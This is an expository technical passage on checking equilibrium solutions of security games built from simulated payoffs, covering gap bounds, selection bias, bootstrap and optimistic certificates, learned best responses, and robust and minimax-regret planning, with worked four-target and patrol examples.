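In *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026) let payoffs change with observable conditions, such as the season in their example of two hotels setting prices. Both players choose their plans using earlier results and keep exploring. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimated payoffs still follow a normal distribution in the limit of many rounds, so a user with enough rounds can attach ordinary confidence intervals to them. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this result doesn't give the number of runs that would guarantee a given accuracy.

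## Checking a solution computed from estimated payoffs

A defender who receives a schedule p and the attacker mixture q from the same program can check the pair without repeating the run. The upper bound U(p) and the lower bound L(q) depend only on the two mixtures and the true payoffs, so mistakes the program made while computing the mixtures don't affect the check. The check is only as reliable as the search for better plans and the measurement of their payoffs.

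### Test both players against every plan

Wellman and colleagues distinguish refuting a proposed equilibrium from confirming it. A single plan that does better against the opponent's mixture refutes it. Confirming it requires the expected payoff of every alternative plan for both players, including plans that never entered a pool. With 560 plans per player, that means computing 1,120 expected payoffs. In a larger game, the search needs an exact oracle or one with a proven error bound.

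When Wang, Liu and colleagues skipped the defender's half of this test on games of that size, they wrongly accepted 36.2% of cases if a linear model had chosen the starting pools and 8.6% if an ensemble of decision trees had. The 95th percentile of the defender's gap, which this shorter test missed, was 0.526 of the payoff scale over all returned solutions with the linear model and 0.103 with the trees, against a tolerance of 0.05. When the program tested both players and enlarged the linear model's pools as needed, the 95th percentile fell to 0.042.

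The attacker's half of the test gives the defender U(p), the most that p can lose, but it doesn't show whether another schedule would lose much less. Skipping the attacker's half is more dangerous than skipping the defender's. In round 1 of the hand-worked run on the four-target game, the guard always stood at target 4, the attacker always struck it, and the defender had nothing to gain by switching. A program that ran only the defender's half would have accepted a schedule that loses 10 to any attacker who strikes target 1.

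### Measure again with new simulations

For an exact equilibrium of the estimated payoff matrix, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is zero when both are computed from those estimates. Recomputing the bounds from the same simulation runs therefore gives a gap of zero again, however wrong the estimates are.

Reusing the runs also introduces selection bias. Suppose two schedules each lose 5 on average, and each estimate independently comes out at 4 or 6 with equal probability. The program picks the schedule with the lower estimate. At least one estimate is 4 in three cases out of four, so the chosen schedule's estimate averages 4.5. With ten equally good schedules it averages 4.002. New runs of the chosen schedule average 5 in both cases.

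*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality for any decision that minimises an average over a sample. In a game the attacker also optimises, so the estimated value can be too high or too low. For an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, however, the estimated gap never exceeds the true gap.

The usual remedy is to choose a solution with one part of the data and evaluate it with another, which *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) describes as the gold standard. This leaves less data for choosing, which is a problem for a defender who has only records of past incidents and can't generate more data by rerunning a simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives the example of matching refugees to locations, where about 30,000 past cases were enough to fit a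 plausible model but too few to test the resulting assignments directly.

In the four-target game, an estimate of 3 instead of 6 for target 2 led to a schedule that seemed to lose at most 2.61. New runs of strike 2 against that schedule would average 5.22 if the error came from sampling noise, but 2.61 again if the simulator itself uses 3 as the value of target 2.

Checking with new runs also takes fewer simulations than estimating the original matrix, because the checker can simulate the mixtures directly. To test an attacker plan j, the checker draws a new defender plan from p for every run and averages the payoffs. Two pools of 100 plans need 200 such averages. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,798 runs per average, or about 360,000 in total, are enough to keep all 200 errors within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The true gap within the pools is then at most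 the measured gap plus 0.1. Estimating all 10,000 matrix entries to the same accuracy takes 25.8 million runs. The highest of the 100 attacker averages will tend to overstate the attacker's best payoff, which tends to make the measured gap too large rather than too small.

This calculation works only if p and q were fixed before the new runs. A user who finds a weakness, adds a plan and solves the game again has used those runs to choose the new strategy, and needs another set of runs to evaluate it.

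When more simulation runs are impractical, the bootstrap can indicate how reliable the result is. It resamples each entry's recorded payoffs with replacement, rebuilds the matrix, and recalculates the regret of the original mixture. Wellman and colleagues apply it to a small auction game with payoffs spread over a range of 28 and 20 runs per entry. A uniform error bound allowed each payoff to be off by up to 5.63, and therefore the regret to exceed 11. Over 50 resampled games, the regret averaged 0.24 and 95% of the values were below 0.72. The true regret was 0.01. But the resampled matrices all vary around the original estimates, so the bootstrap can miss a plan whose estimate was far too low, and it cannot assess a plan that was never simulated.

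### The optimistic certificate

The program may have simulated only part of the matrix and filled in the rest with predictions. Lanier and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't rely on those predictions. It replaces every missing payoff with the best one the deviating player could get. For the attacker that is the highest payoff in the game, and for the defender, who wants low payoffs, it is the lowest.

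In a zero-sum game the calculation has three steps:

1. Fill the missing entries with the highest possible payoff and find the attacker's best plan against p. Call its payoff U⁺.
2. Fill the missing entries with the lowest possible payoff and find the defender's best plan against q. Call its loss L⁻.
3. Add a margin ζ on each side, chosen so that with high probability every simulated entry is within ζ of the truth. Then

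gap ≤ U⁺ − L⁻ + 2ζ.

The bound holds because each simulated entry is within ζ of the true payoff, and each missing entry is replaced by a value at least as good for the deviating player. It needs no separate term for solver error because U⁺ and L⁻ are worst cases for the mixtures the solver actually returned.

Lanier and colleagues state the bound for general-sum games, where it limits each player's regret separately. It subtracts the player's estimated payoff at (p, q) from the best optimistic deviation. The user must therefore have simulated every entry that pairs a plan in the support of p with one in the support of q, because a prediction that is too high there could hide some of the regret. For a missing entry, the user can substitute the player's lowest possible payoff, which makes the bound valid but looser. The zero-sum gap doesn't contain the payoff at (p, q), so the formula above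 holds whichever entries the user has simulated. It is tight only if most of the rows in the support of p and the columns in the support of q are complete.

Suppose that payoffs in the four-target game lie between 0 and 10, that the user has simulated ten of the 16 entries, and that the averages happen to equal the true payoffs:

| | strike 1 | strike 2 | strike 3 | strike 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
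| cover 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| cover 2 | 10 | 0 | missing | 2 |
| cover 3 | 10 | 6 | missing | missing |
| cover 4 | missing | 6 | missing | missing |

The program returned p = (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) and q = (0.375, 0.625, 0, 0). Against p, strikes 1 and 2 each earn 3.75 and strike 4 earns 2. Replacing the missing payoff with 10 gives strike 3 a payoff of 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 10 = 5.625, the largest of these values, so U⁺ = 5.625. Against q, covers 1 and 2 each lose 3.75 and cover 3 loses 7.5. Replacing the missing payoff with 0 gives cover 4 a loss of 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. The smallest loss is therefore 3.75, so L⁻ = 3.75. If ζ = 0.2, the gap is at most 5.625 − 3.75 + 0.4 = 2.275.

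Most of this figure comes from strike 3. If the user simulates cover 2 against strike 3 and finds a payoff of 3, U⁺ falls to 3.75 and the bound on the gap falls to 0.4. The other five missing entries do not need to be simulated. Four have no weight in either calculation, and the fifth, cover 4 against strike 1, would make cover 4 no better than covers 1 and 2 even at its most favourable value.

On Lanier and colleagues' test games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the certificate held in all 48 runs but was very loose. It averaged 0.935 and 0.938 on two versions of the hidden-quality game and 0.516 on Colonel Blotto, while the true regrets averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. The program had used only four simulations per payoff entry, which made the margin 0.481. Most of the rest came from plans in the final supports that the program hadn't fully simulated. Simulating those plans removes their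 contribution, and using more simulations per entry reduces the margin.

The certificate covers only the plans in the matrix, and its margin doesn't include modelling error.

### When the best responses were learned

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed judging a strategy by how much an opponent trained by reinforcement learning can gain against it. In small games, this measure converged to the exact worst case. In large games, the trained opponent learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games.

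A trained attacker earns at most U(p) against p, because U(p) is what the best possible attacker would earn. Likewise, a trained defender loses at least L(q) against q. The measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the true gap, apart from noise in the evaluation.

Training several opponents raises this limit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method for controlling thousands of agents, trains three best responses with different algorithms, gives each 50,000 simulated games, and uses the one that gains most. The winner's reported payoff should come from new games, to avoid selection bias.

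It also helps to test the trained opponent on strategies with known weaknesses. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) does this for takeover auctions. It solves a small version of the auction exactly, weakens the equilibrium by mixing in random bids, and compares the trained opponent's gain with the exact worst case. The simulations couldn't distinguish gains below about 0.010 from zero, so when the measured gain is zero on the auction that is too large to solve, the paper takes the true gain to be below about 0.010. It does not treat this as a certificate, and the interpretation is right only if the opponent trains as well on the large game as on the small ones.

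A defender can run a similar test on the four-target game. The attacker can earn 7.5 against a guard who picks each target with equal probability. If a trained attacker earns only 4 against this guard, it is too weak to use for testing any other schedule.

### Planning for a set of possible payoffs

If the payoffs are still uncertain after as much simulation as is practical, the defender can plan for a set of possible payoffs. The set may be given by an interval for each matrix entry, or by a range for parameters such as the value of a target.

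The simplest approach minimises the defender's worst loss over the set of possible payoff matrices. If each payoff has its own interval, the worst case for any defender strategy p has every payoff at the top of its interval, so the defender solves an ordinary game on those upper ends and the double-oracle loop needs no changes. If the set is a list of scenarios, each attacker column becomes an attack plan paired with a scenario, and the attacker's oracle searches over both.

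Planning for the worst case matters only when some payoffs are much less certain than others. If all the intervals have the same width, moving from the middle of each interval to the top adds the same amount to every payoff, which leaves the optimal mixtures as they were.

Suppose one guard protects two targets. Target A is worth 6, and target B is worth somewhere between 2 and 10. A defender who plans for the worst case treats B as worth 10 and has an expected loss of at most 3.75. If B is really worth 2, this defender's expected loss is still 3.75, while a defender who knew the true value would have an expected loss of 1.5.

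An alternative criterion, minimax regret, minimises the largest excess loss, meaning the loss above what a defender who knew the true payoffs would have had. (The regret of a player elsewhere in this text compares plans under one set of payoffs.) The table compares the two criteria with a defender who plans for the midpoint, 6:

| Defender plans for | Probability of covering A | Loss if B is worth 2 | Loss if B is worth 10 | Largest excess loss |
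|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Smallest excess loss | 0.516 | 2.91 | 5.16 | 1.41 |

The minimax-regret schedule is close to the midpoint schedule here. It does better than the worst-case schedule if the loss at B turns out to be low, but its own loss could reach 5.16 instead of 3.75. A defender who must keep the loss under a fixed limit should use the worst-case schedule.

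Double oracle can also solve the regret version. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016), in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, treat it as a game between a planner and "nature", which chooses the costs. Suppose a planner takes road 1 or road 2 with equal probability. Road 1 costs between 3 and 5 and road 2 between 2 and 8. Nature's oracle finds the costs that maximise the planner's excess cost as follows:

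1. Give each road its lowest cost plus the width of its interval times the probability that the planner uses it. This gives 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 for road 1 and 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 for road 2.
2. Find the cheapest route at these costs, which is road 1.
3. Set the roads on that route to their lowest cost and all others to their highest, which gives 3 and 8.

The planner's average cost is then 5.5, which is 2.5 more than the best route's cost of 3. The planner's oracle finds the route with the lowest cost under the average of nature's costs. Each oracle therefore needs only one ordinary shortest-path search.

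The same approach is harder to use when finding the best plan for known payoffs is itself a large problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) applies it to ranger patrols against poachers. In the paper's data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, the estimated deterrent effect of past patrols varied from −0.04 to −0.31 depending on the time windows used. In the paper's game, nature chooses such parameters from given ranges, and the poachers follow the resulting behaviour model instead of choosing a best response.

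Each entry in this game's payoff matrix is the extra wildlife lost under a patrol policy compared with the best policy for the same parameters, so the program must train that best policy too. Nature's oracle searches for the parameters and the best policy together. If training falls short of the best policy, the entry understates the extra loss, and the patrol looks safer than it is. Both oracles are learned, so the loop's stopping test, like any other measured gap, can miss a better response.

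*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes ARROW, an algorithm for security games with a strategic attacker. ARROW takes an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs and tightens upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible excess loss until they meet.

Planning for a set of possible payoffs protects the defender only if the true payoffs lie inside it, and a set wide enough to be safe can make the schedule too cautious. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, show this in a capture-the-flag game where one team doesn't know where the other has hidden its flag. A team that prepares for every possible distribution of hiding places in effect concentrates on the hardest one, however unlikely it is. Aggarwal and How instead minimise the largest excess loss over the plausible hiding places, without assuming how likely each is. In their experiments,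 this did substantially better in the worst case than the ordinary equilibrium for a fixed distribution. The drawback is that a place considered rare gets little protection, which is a risk if the opponent knows which places those are. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) points out that with several defenders, there may be no single worst case for all of them.

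### What a report of the solution should state

A reader should be able to judge the schedule without access to the program. The report should give:

- the mixture p, and an upper limit on U(p) with its confidence level, since this is the loss the defender has to plan for;
- the gap, with the bounds for both players separately;
- how the program searched for better plans on each side, and whether the oracle was exact, had a proven error bound or was learned (a learned oracle also needs its training budget and its results on strategies with known weaknesses);
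- how many plans each pool held, which entries the user simulated, and how many runs each entry received;
- whether the final bounds come from new runs, and if not, which margin covers the reuse;
- what the simulator assumes about guards, attackers and target values, and how far those assumptions could be from the truth;
- the set of payoffs and the criterion, if the defender planned for more than one estimate.

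For the four-target schedule, such a report would state that p covers target 1 with probability 0.625 and target 2 with probability 0.375. It would give upper bounds of 3.95 on the attacker's expected payoff and 0.4 on the gap, at the confidence level used to set ζ, based on 11 simulated entries out of 16. It would add that these bounds cover all four plans of each player and depend on the simulator's target values, which more runs can't verify.
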